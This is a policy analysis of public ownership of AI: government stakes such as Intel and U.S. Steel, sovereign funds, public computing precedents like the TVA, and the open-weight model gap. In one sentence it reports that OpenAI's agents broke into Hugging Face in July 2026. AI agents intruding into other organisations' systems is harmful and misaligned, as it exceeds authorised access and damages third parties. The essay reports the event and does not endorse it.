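| Votes | Half of every class of share | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Board seats | As many as the votes allow | None offered | Unspecified |
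| Manager | Seven-member commission | A shared public fund | No formal fund yet |
| Status, December 2026 | Not passed | No announced agreement | Under discussion |

### Intel, ByteDance and U.S. Steel

Governments have obtained very different rights from their existing stakes. In August 2025 the United States agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for 9.9% of its shares, using grants and other funding it had already promised the company. By April 2026 the stake was worth $36 billion, a paper gain of $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

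The US government became Intel's largest shareholder but took no seat on its board. Hindustan Times reports in *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* that Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. On paper, the deal gave the government a right to share in Intel's profits but hardly any say in its decisions.

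China's government obtained more influence with a much smaller stake. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. ByteDance owns the video app Douyin and also develops AI models. The director can't outvote the other two, but can see the subsidiary's plans and object early. The US government's stake in Intel doesn't let it see the company's plans or object to them in this way.

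A golden share can give its holder a veto without any claim on profits. The United States obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. It lets the government block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or closing some plants early. That September, U.S. Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive and warned that the government would use its veto, and the company dropped the plan.

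Granite City was an easy case for a veto because everyone could see what the company proposed to stop doing. A government with a golden share in an AI developer could block a release or a sale of the company, but it would need engineers to judge whether a training run was dangerous. A veto also does little to make a company do more, such as spend more on safety research. A government can also hold back models without owning shares, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

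### Norway's and Alaska's funds

Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but it may hold no more than 10% of the voting shares in any one listed company, a rule that prevents it from becoming a controlling owner. It votes at shareholder meetings, though it often loses. In November 2025 it voted against Tesla's pay package for Elon Musk, which was worth up to $1 trillion. The fund owned just over 1% of Tesla, and more than 75% of the votes cast supported the package.

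Norway's fund is therefore a poor model for the control that Sanders wants, since his 50% would be five times its cap. The cap spreads the fund's risk and keeps it a financial investor. The fund also invests only abroad, so it does not own shares in the Norwegian companies that its government regulates.

Alaska's Permanent Fund gives the public even less control over an industry. It invests part of the state's oil revenue and has more than $89 billion in assets. It paid residents dividends of $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 each in 2025. The dividends give residents no vote in the companies that drill for the oil, so a fund modelled on Alaska's would mainly distribute money to the public.

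Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to using either fund as a precedent. He argues in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is also a public resource, because developers trained their models on humanity's books, songs, research and conversations. If he is right, the public has a claim to some of the profits. Giving a commission in Washington the power to decide what companies train would still require a separate argument.

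### Full nationalisation

Some socialists want the public to own whole companies. Seth Ackerman, an editor at *Jacobin*, proposed in his 2012 essay *The Red and the Black*, which does not discuss AI, that a public fund buy out the private owners of financial assets while firms remained autonomous and kept competing with one another. He wanted to keep the information that prices and profits provide without leaving private owners in control of investment.

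For AI, the argument is that private investors would still press for returns if the public held only a partial stake. A sole public owner could accept lower profits, make laboratories share their safety findings and cancel a training run without having to outvote other shareholders. It could also slow several developers at once, which the Sanders bill might forbid.

Nationalisation would be expensive, though. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were worth more than $2.5 trillion in November 2026, and the government would owe compensation for whatever it took. A president also could not easily do it without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

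Owning a company also does not provide the expertise to run it. In August 1918 the US government took control of the telephone network, but it left AT&T's managers to run it and returned it a year later. A nationalised AI laboratory would similarly depend on its researchers, who could resign.

Opponents fear what the government would do with such power. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies by default, because policies built around worst cases prevent many of the best outcomes. American Action Forum makes a similar argument against even partial ownership. It expects officials to pick winners, companies to use their government directors to lobby for barriers against newcomers, and suppliers to compete for White House connections instead of making better products.

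These dangers are real, but they depend on how the government sets up its ownership. Ackerman's competing public firms would leave several people deciding what to build, whereas a single national laboratory might leave only one. Thierer's default is also less persuasive if a mistake could cause irreversible harm, because people couldn't learn from the failure and try something else.

### The government as owner and regulator

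DeHaven compares a government that owns shares in companies it regulates to a referee with a stake in the teams. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, he warns that such a government could favour those companies over their competitors. The conflict of interest grows with the stake. If a safety rule reduced AI companies' value by $100 billion, a fund with 5% would lose $5 billion on paper and a fund with 50% would lose $50 billion.

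One reply is that the government already profits from the companies it regulates, because it collects 21% of their profits in federal tax. If it also owned half of a company, its claim on every $100 of profit would rise from $21 to $60.50, because it would be entitled to half of the $79 left after tax. The reply is therefore fairly strong for a 5% stake but much weaker for a 50% one.

This conflict of interest can also arise without shares. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule that gives the government part of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China, according to Mint. The government restricts these sales to protect national security, but earns money each time it allows one.

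Separating the government's role as owner from its role as regulator would help. In Norway, one ministry manages the state's two-thirds holding in the oil company Equinor, another sets oil policy, and a separate authority supervises offshore safety. The commission that the Sanders bill would create inside the Treasury would not be responsible for regulating AI. Owning half of every large AI developer would also give the government less reason to favour one company over its competitors than owning part of Intel alone does.

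Public ownership of half of each large developer could weaken competition among them, as having the same shareholders did among the Standard Oil companies after the 1911 breakup. American Action Forum points out that the law generally bans anyone from being a director of two competing companies. The forum doubts that the bill's ban on coordination would work if every government director had the same goals.

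### The president or the public

A public stake may strengthen the president more than anyone else. The federal government acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, by the Cato Institute's count. The administration did this without specific approval from Congress, using existing laws such as the CHIPS Act and converting government loans into shares. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues and set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel for them. The current holdings have neither, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

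Some stakes are also tied to Trump personally. He announced the Intel deal days after calling for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. U.S. Steel's charter gives the golden share's vetoes to Trump or his designee while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. CBS News reports that Trump holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

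Sanders tries to prevent this kind of control. The president could choose commissioners only from the congressional leaders' lists and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to the same party. But the majority party in each chamber would control the lists, and the other three commissioners would not have to come from the opposition. The courts might also strike down the limits on removal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the head of the federal consumer finance agency at will, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

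Presidents can already influence AI companies without owning them, so refusing public stakes would not end that influence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026 amid questions about national security. The board brought him back eleven days later, after Trump had contacted it personally and senior officials had given assurances, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. The public could more easily monitor a commission that published its votes than personal contact between a president and a board. Citizens would still have no direct vote in the fund and could influence it only by electing the president and Congress.

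### A public that profits from faster growth

A shareholding could also give voters a reason to oppose the caution its supporters hope for. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concludes that the government would have a financial incentive to help the company grow. Households might have the same incentive. If a pause reduced AI share prices by 20%, an annual payment of $1,000 per person tied to the fund's value would fall to $800, and a family of four would lose $800 a year.

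Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who depended on the payments would still lose income. They might blame the commission if it had voted for the pause.

The same families have other interests, however. Receiving $1,000 would do little to compensate a worker who lost a $50,000 job to AI, and nobody would be better off if faster development caused a disaster. The bill's commissioners would not have to maximise returns either. These replies are reasonable, but job losses and accidents are uncertain and affect different people at different times, while everyone would notice a smaller cheque. No country has paid its citizens a dividend from a controlling stake in its AI companies, so the size of the effect is unknown.

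A diversified fund would weaken the incentive to speed up AI. OpenAI's proposed fund would invest in a range of long-term assets, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*, and Norway spreads its money across thousands of companies. But a fund that starts with AI shares has to sell some to diversify, and it loses votes when it does. Congress could instead let the fund keep its shares and pay citizens a fixed amount from general taxation, so a vote to delay a model would not immediately reduce anyone's payment.

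## Can public computing and public laboratories rival private ones?

Public computing can rival private computing for academic research and for models some way behind the frontier. It can't yet do so at the frontier, where the largest private data centre has more than twenty times the power of the largest public supercomputers with published figures. But a public supplier can influence private ones without matching their size.

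A public computing supplier can put pressure on private ones by showing what computing costs to provide. If a cloud company rents out a chip for $3 an hour and a public data centre covers all its costs at $2, customers and regulators can see that the company could probably charge less, and it may cut its price before any customers leave. A public supplier can also take in researchers or governments when a private company refuses to serve them or sets terms they can't accept. The price comparison is useful only if the public supplier counts its costs honestly. To be an alternative for users, it also needs room for them and a good enough service.

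### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* cites the Tennessee Valley Authority as a precedent for public management of computing, electricity and data. Congress created the TVA, a federally owned corporation, in 1933 to develop one of the poorest parts of the United States. It built dams and sold the electricity mainly to towns and cooperatives. Private holding companies dominated the industry. Reavis's *The History of Economic Thought Surrounding the Public Utility Holding Company Act* (2007) reports that the three largest groups controlled 44.5% of private utilities' output. President Roosevelt thought state regulators were too weak to restrain these companies, and wanted the TVA's prices to serve as a yardstick for judging theirs.

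The TVA charged about 2.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, half the national average of 5.5 cents. Private utilities such as Alabama Power lowered their rates by an average of 30% and still made respectable profits, according to Financial History (2022). This suggests they could have charged less all along, although customers also used more electricity at the lower prices, which helped cover the companies' fixed costs.

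Roosevelt's government also lent money to towns that wanted to build their own power plants. In some places the private utility cut its rates as soon as the town applied for a loan. The companies called this extortion, and Congress later told officials to refuse loans to any town that had not first offered to buy the private plant at a reasonable price.

Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition*, concluded that this competition produced better results than the usual approach of regulating a monopoly's prices. According to Reavis, Emmons found that the separate policy of breaking up holding companies had no measurable effect on rates. Emmons (1997), in *Implications Of Ownership, Regulation, And Market Structure For Performance*, used 1930 and 1942 data on utilities in cities of at least 50,000 people to estimate how ownership, regulation and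 competition affected the industry.

Large cities may not represent the whole country. *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity* (Kitchens and Jaworski, 2016) uses prices from more than 15,000 markets, covering nearly all household electricity. The gap between public and private prices was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. Kitchens and Jaworski think private companies kept prices down because towns could otherwise take over the service. But prices would also be similar if ownership had never mattered much, so the small gap does not prove that the threat worked.

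The yardstick was also a questionable measure of what private companies should charge. The TVA had federal money, and its dams served navigation and flood control as well as electricity. Its accountants therefore had to decide how much of the dams' cost to charge to electricity customers. A public AI data centre would raise the same problem if it did not count the cost of its land, buildings or staff.

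Competition between the TVA and private utilities did not last in much of Tennessee. After years of lawsuits, the TVA and local public bodies bought the Tennessee Electric Power Company for $78.4 million in 1939. Neuburger (2024) argues that the TVA itself became a monopoly as powerful as any private utility, and that it imposed unusually onerous contracts on local distributors in 2019. Distributors that signed must give twenty years' notice to leave. In 1959, Congress restricted the TVA to its own territory, a limit known as the "fence". TVA Watch, a coalition that included competing utilities, accused the TVA of trying to get round this limit.

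The TVA's wider economic effects are easier to measure than its effect on prices. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compared the TVA's 163 counties with similar counties elsewhere, including those in the areas of six similar authorities that Congress considered but never created, and adjusted for 38 characteristics from before the programme. From 1940 to 1960, when federal subsidies were highest, manufacturing employment grew roughly 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA region. It still grew about 3 points faster per decade from 1960 to 2000, after the subsidies had mostly ended, but the earlier gains in farm employment disappeared.

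Some of this growth came at the expense of other regions. Kline and Moretti estimated that, as workers moved, losses elsewhere cancelled out the benefits of having many manufacturers close together. But the new infrastructure raised national manufacturing productivity by 0.3%. They put the programme's long-run benefits at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion.

Electricity may not have been the main reason for the TVA's results. Kitchens (2014), in *The Role of Publicly Provided Electricity in Economic Development*, found that the TVA had little impact on growth in the South. According to Kline and Moretti, an earlier version of his work compared counties near the dams with others farther away in the same state, which helps to isolate the effect of electricity. Their own estimate covers the whole programme, including roads and a 650-mile canal. A government that offered only cheap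 computing, the equivalent of the TVA's cheap electricity, might therefore achieve much less than the TVA did.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project is a better precedent for a public laboratory. It began in 1990 as an international effort to sequence human DNA by 2005. In 1996 its scientists agreed in Bermuda to post new data online within a day. Two years later the biologist Craig Venter founded Celera, a company that planned to sequence the genome in three years and sell access to its database. Scientists on the public project objected to his plan to release data only every three months. Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never" (Kabata and Thaldar, 2023, *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*).

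Competition changed what both projects did. The public project asked for more money and brought its rough draft forward to 2000, so Celera probably made it faster. Sceptics argued that industry could do the whole job better. *The Bermuda Triangle* recounts that the public project's supporters could reply that scientists around the world were already using its data, while nothing held Celera to its promise of quarterly releases. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001.

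Celera used contracts to control the genes that only it had sequenced. A company that wanted to sell a product based on one of these genes had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced it, which happened by 2003 at the latest.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how Celera's temporary restrictions affected later research. Celera had held 1,682 of 27,882 genes (about 6%) for some time. By 2009 these genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% featured in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

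The public project might have reached the most promising genes first, which would make Celera's restrictions seem more harmful than they were. Williams therefore checked whether research on a given gene increased once the restrictions ended. She also checked whether the genes Celera had held longer attracted less research than its other genes. Measures of how promising a gene looked beforehand did not predict when the public project would reach it, which makes these comparisons more convincing. She concluded that the restrictions had reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%, even though everyone knew they would soon end.

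Williams did not judge whether Celera did more harm than good. If Celera sped up the sequencing, all later research could start earlier. She suggested that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to put the genes it had sequenced in the public domain, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone else.

The public project limited Celera's restrictions to about two years, and without it they could have lasted much longer. It was also larger than Celera, with a budget of about $3 billion over fifteen years, roughly ten times what Celera is thought to have spent. No public AI laboratory today is larger than its private rivals.

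Public funding did not guarantee open data either. In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health, a leading funder of the project, applied for patents on 337 gene fragments that Venter had sequenced while working there. Foreign scientists objected, and the Bermuda agreement later set a clear rule for the project on sharing data.

### The NSFNET backbone

The United States once owned a central part of the internet and gave it up. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, paid for a network, NSFNET, from the mid-1980s. Its backbone, a set of fast long-distance links, connected regional networks and universities. From 1988, Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, ran the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI.

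The NSF allowed only research and educational traffic on the backbone, so businesses needed other networks. In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI set up a non-profit company, ANS, to operate the backbone. ANS began selling commercial access over the same equipment, and competitors complained that it had an unfair advantage. The NSF decided to leave the business to several companies, and shut down the backbone in April 1995. Private networks took over the traffic and exchanged it at a few connection points.

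Privatisation made it easier for businesses to use the internet, which grew very quickly afterwards. But the government no longer decided who could connect or on what terms, and it attached few lasting conditions to privatisation. By 1998 competition authorities were worried that a merger between MCI and WorldCom would give one company control of too much of the private backbone, and they made MCI sell its internet business first. Ben Tarnoff argues in *Internet for the People* (2022) that the government could have kept a public network alongside the private ones. Nobody can tell how well that would have worked, but it would have let the government offer customers an alternative as well as enforce competition law.

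### Public AI programmes in late 2026

To provide public AI, some governments pay for computing time, others own supercomputers, and Switzerland has published a complete model.

| Programme | Money | Computing | Who decides on access | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | $2.6 billion over six years proposed; up to $35 million offered for an operations centre | Federal supercomputers and donated cloud credits | The NSF and its partners, after reviewing applications | Pilot since 2024 |
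| CalCompute, California | None in the founding law | None yet | Not yet settled | Plan due by January 2027 |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27, including supercomputers | 19 sites; about 24,000 chips in the largest machine | EuroHPC and the host countries | Sites chosen, some running |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned | Up to five sites, over 100,000 chips each | Public and private partners | None running |
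| Apertus, Switzerland | At least 20 million francs for the wider Swiss AI Initiative | Up to 4,096 chips for training | Anyone can download the model | Released in 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years | More than 38,000 chips | The mission approves subsidised users | Running |

The NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Microsoft promised $20 million of cloud credits and Nvidia $30 million of support. Sitaraman and Pascal call the programme small and "not truly public". In 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, but the $35 million on offer would pay for five years of coordination, not a large new supercomputer.

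CalCompute, California's proposed public computing cluster, is still further from being a real alternative. SB 53, the state law that imposes safety duties on large developers, also requires a group of fourteen people, including researchers, union representatives and consumer advocates, to write a plan for the cluster. But this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

EuroHPC, a partnership of the European Union, national governments and industry groups, awards computing time to researchers and companies through competitive applications. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, cost about €500 million and opened in September 2025. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be much larger, but private investors would provide most of the money, and EU governments approved the legal basis for them only in January 2026. Each site's public role will depend more on how much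 computing time it reserves for public projects than on whether the EU calls it public.

India owns almost none of the computing that its AI mission provides. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users. The average subsidised price is about 65 rupees an hour, or less than a dollar. In February 2026 the technology minister announced another 20,000 chips. The scheme gives Indian start-ups cheaper computing, but its low price is a poor measure of whether public computing can rival private computing, because it partly reflects the subsidy.

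None of the working programmes gives its users much authority over its rules. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, treats NAIRR and EuroHPC as pooled resources that communities might govern for themselves, like a shared fishery. One of the principles he applies, from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, is that most people affected by the rules can help change them. Researchers who apply for time on JUPITER can't help change its rules, but CalCompute's planners could still include such a right for users in their proposal.

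### How far behind public systems are

The largest private data centre uses far more power than any public supercomputer with published figures. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists Colossus 2, which serves Elon Musk's xAI, at about 946 megawatts. Aurora, a US government supercomputer near Chicago, draws about 39 megawatts in benchmark tests, and JUPITER needs up to about 17 megawatts. Colossus 2's capacity is therefore about 24 times Aurora's draw and about 56 times JUPITER's maximum. The gap in useful AI computing is probably wider, because Aurora and JUPITER have older chips.

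In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced plans for a much larger machine, Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, Solstice will use 150 to 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the power Colossus 2 already has.

The gap in spending is even larger. The biggest cloud and internet companies are projected to spend $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or almost $2 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the six-year NAIRR proposal in about 31 hours, the five-year IndiaAI budget in about 15 hours, and Europe's €20 billion for gigafactories (about $23 billion) in roughly 12 days. Only part of this spending goes on training new models, because the companies also serve hundreds of millions of customers, but even a tenth of it would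 be $72.5 billion a year.

### What a smaller public system can do

A public supercomputer can train a useful model if its owners are willing to make other users wait. Researchers at two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at six operations per parameter per token:

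6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one-sixteenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. If all 24,000 of JUPITER's chips worked on one model and each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second.

| Training run | Operations | Time on the whole of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, larger version | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | About 8 days |
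| SB 53 threshold | 10²⁶ | About 4 months |
| Ten times the threshold | 10²⁷ | More than 3 years |

JUPITER could therefore train a model large enough to fall under SB 53, but only if climate scientists and all its other users had no access to it for four months. Failed runs and smaller experiments would take additional time. If a model required ten times the SB 53 threshold, private developers would have released several newer models before JUPITER finished training it.

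Much useful work needs far less computing. Public researchers can test models for dangerous abilities, study how they work inside, and train models for medicine or for languages with few paying customers. The Swiss team behind Apertus published its data and training methods as well as its weights, so outsiders can check how the team built it. A government could also run an existing open-weight model in its own data centre for a small fraction of the cost of training one.

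A public laboratory can also give the government people who understand frontier AI. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that permanent technical staff would be better at judging what private companies sell, and less likely to overpay for it. These staff could also help a regulator that would otherwise have to rely on the companies for its tests. The staff would still need access to the companies' newest models, which a public supercomputer cannot provide.

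The price comparison is also weaker for AI models than it was for electricity. A kilowatt-hour from the TVA was as good as one from Alabama Power, but a customer who needs a frontier model to write software will not accept Apertus just because it is free. Public systems could put some pressure on the price of renting chips or using ordinary models, but very little on the price of the best models.

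### Dependence on the same suppliers

Critics can fairly say that public AI relies on the companies it is supposed to restrain. JUPITER and the computer that trained Apertus both use Nvidia chips, so building more public data centres would send Nvidia more money. Solstice relies on Oracle as well as Nvidia, and NAIRR depends partly on donated cloud credits.

These forms of dependence don't give the suppliers equal power, though. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, as Anthropic did to comply with the US government's order in June 2026. A chipmaker has much less influence over a machine after selling it. If Nvidia stopped supplying Switzerland, the Swiss could keep using their existing computer for years, although they would struggle to repair or replace it. The US government could also use export controls to block new chips. Public ownership therefore protects a country much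 better against a sudden loss of access than against falling behind.

Governments could reduce this dependence by buying chips from more than one company. Aurora uses Intel chips, and some other US government supercomputers use AMD's. Public buyers might also pool their orders to bargain for better terms, although they would have little leverage while chips are scarce. A laboratory shared by several countries could place larger orders than any of them could alone.

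### Misuse by governments

A government can use public computing for purposes that many researchers would refuse to support. El Capitan, a California supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, exists mainly to maintain American nuclear weapons. A public AI laboratory could develop surveillance tools or weapons, and secrecy laws might make its work harder to examine than a private company's.

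Officials can also favour research they like. The NSF, which leads NAIRR, cancelled more than a thousand research grants in 2025, many of them on diversity or misinformation. It could treat applications for computing time in the same way. A separate public corporation is not necessarily independent of the president. In 2025 President Trump dismissed three directors of the TVA, leaving its board unable to make many decisions for months.

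These are stronger arguments against a single national laboratory than against public computing in general. Published rules and outside reviewers would make political favouritism easier to spot, though an administration could change both. Separate funders offer more protection. If California's legislature paid for CalCompute, for example, the state could give computing time to researchers the NSF had turned away.

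## Does releasing model weights spread power?

Releasing a model's weights gives many people power over how they use that model, but little say in what its developer trains next. After the release, nobody, including the developer and its government, can withdraw the model.

### What a holder of open weights can and can't do

Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without an account. They can keep their data to themselves, train the model further on their own texts and go on using it after the developer stops supporting it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, points out that this gives users a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. Some licences do restrict use, however, including the one for Google's Gemma 4.

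Anyone who downloads a model's weights still needs computing power to run it. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. A leading data-centre chip has roughly 140 to 290 gigabytes, so the model needs at least four to eight such chips, and most users will rent them. Smaller models can run at home. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

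The Swiss team behind Apertus published its training data with the weights, but developers rarely do this, so people who download a model usually can't rebuild it or check what went into it. Users also can't make a developer publish the weights of its next model. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but withheld those of their successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but has sold others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API.

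Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom's distinction between open access, where anyone can take from a resource, and a commons, whose users make its rules together. Most open-weight models are closer to open access. BLOOM, which the BigScience collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, was closer to a commons because hundreds of volunteer researchers helped decide how to build it.

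### How far behind open models are

Open models would give users little bargaining power if they were years behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time since that date.

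Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 and was released on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. On these scores alone, Kimi was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an earlier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. The average lag was four months under this generous test and six months when they required a strictly higher score.

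Open models may lag closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. That would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But private tests may exaggerate the gap if they rely on outside hosting companies that run the open models badly.

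AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

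CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models on a separate cyber index. Across all these estimates, the lag is about four to eight months. That is short compared with an antitrust case, but long enough for a closed developer to win many customers with a better model.

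### Chinese suppliers and Singapore's choice

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. The table gives some examples, with their scores in Epoch AI's index and a closed model for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Country | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | China | February 2026 | 146.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | China | December 2025 | 146.5 |
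| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | China | July 2025 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | United States | August 2025 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | OpenAI | United States | April 2026 | 158.2 |

Singapore has used open models from both the United States and China. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, develops the Sea-Lion models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained its first small models from scratch, then built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Alibaba had trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, or about 0.3% as much.

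Choosing Qwen gave Singapore some independence. It did not need Meta's permission to switch models, and Alibaba can't take the weights back. But Singapore still relies on another company to train the base model, and that company is now Chinese instead of American. If Alibaba stopped publishing new weights, Singapore could keep its current model while better ones appeared elsewhere, or look for another supplier, though most of the strongest candidates would also be Chinese.

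### Can openness leave concentration intact?

Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* that openness alone does not spread power. Others can inspect, reuse and extend an open model, but a few companies still control most of the computing power and development software. The three researchers also warn that companies use the language of openness to resist regulation, a practice critics call openwashing. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. The letter's arguments may be right, but several signatories sell the computing power that such models need.

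Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will provide much competition. A cloud company can favour its own models over open ones, or build its own models into products that people already use. Some licences forbid using an open product to compete with its owner. A dominant company can also profit from openness. Google published its Android operating system, and outside developers wrote applications that helped Google compete with Apple, but phone buyers still have only two practical choices. Meta published PyTorch, a set of programming tools that many AI researchers use, which makes it easier for Meta to adopt their work.

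Their Linux example is less convincing. They say that Linux, a free operating system, has not challenged Windows or Apple's iOS at scale, but it is the most common system on servers and runs much of Microsoft's own cloud. They also wrote in 2024, before Chinese open models had won many customers. Their objection about chips and data centres still holds, because a company that switches from Claude to Kimi may well rent the same Nvidia chips from the same cloud company.

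### Limits on what closed developers can charge or forbid

Open models can limit a closed developer's prices without displacing it. Suppose an open model does a job for $6, and a closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the customer $5. The customer will pay at most $11 for the closed model. If a better open model reduces that saving to $1, the limit falls to $7.

Open models cost less to use than closed ones in AISI's tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at advertised prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. DW reports that more companies are turning to open models to save money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's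 annualised revenue above $65 billion.

These figures also suggest the limit on prices is fairly loose. Anthropic charged more than twice as much as Z.ai for the same results on those tasks, and its revenue kept growing. Customers may be paying for better performance on harder work, or may not trust a Chinese model with their code.

Open models do more to weaken a closed developer's power to refuse service. A company like Cursor, whose supplier may end the contract, can keep using an open model as long as it has somewhere to run it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, and OpenAI could not have switched that model off.

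All this depends on somebody continuing to pay for new open models. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so. People who download models usually run them on Nvidia chips, while Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are developing their own chips to rely less on Nvidia (Fortune, 2026).

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where people publish and download open models. Nvidia gave the price as $12.93 billion and said more than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* splits the price into $11.9 billion for the company and $1 billion in shares to retain staff. Fortune (2026) puts the total at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, so Nvidia was paying for more than the existing business.

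In late 2025, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want a dominant investor, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, now says the site will be neutral within Nvidia.

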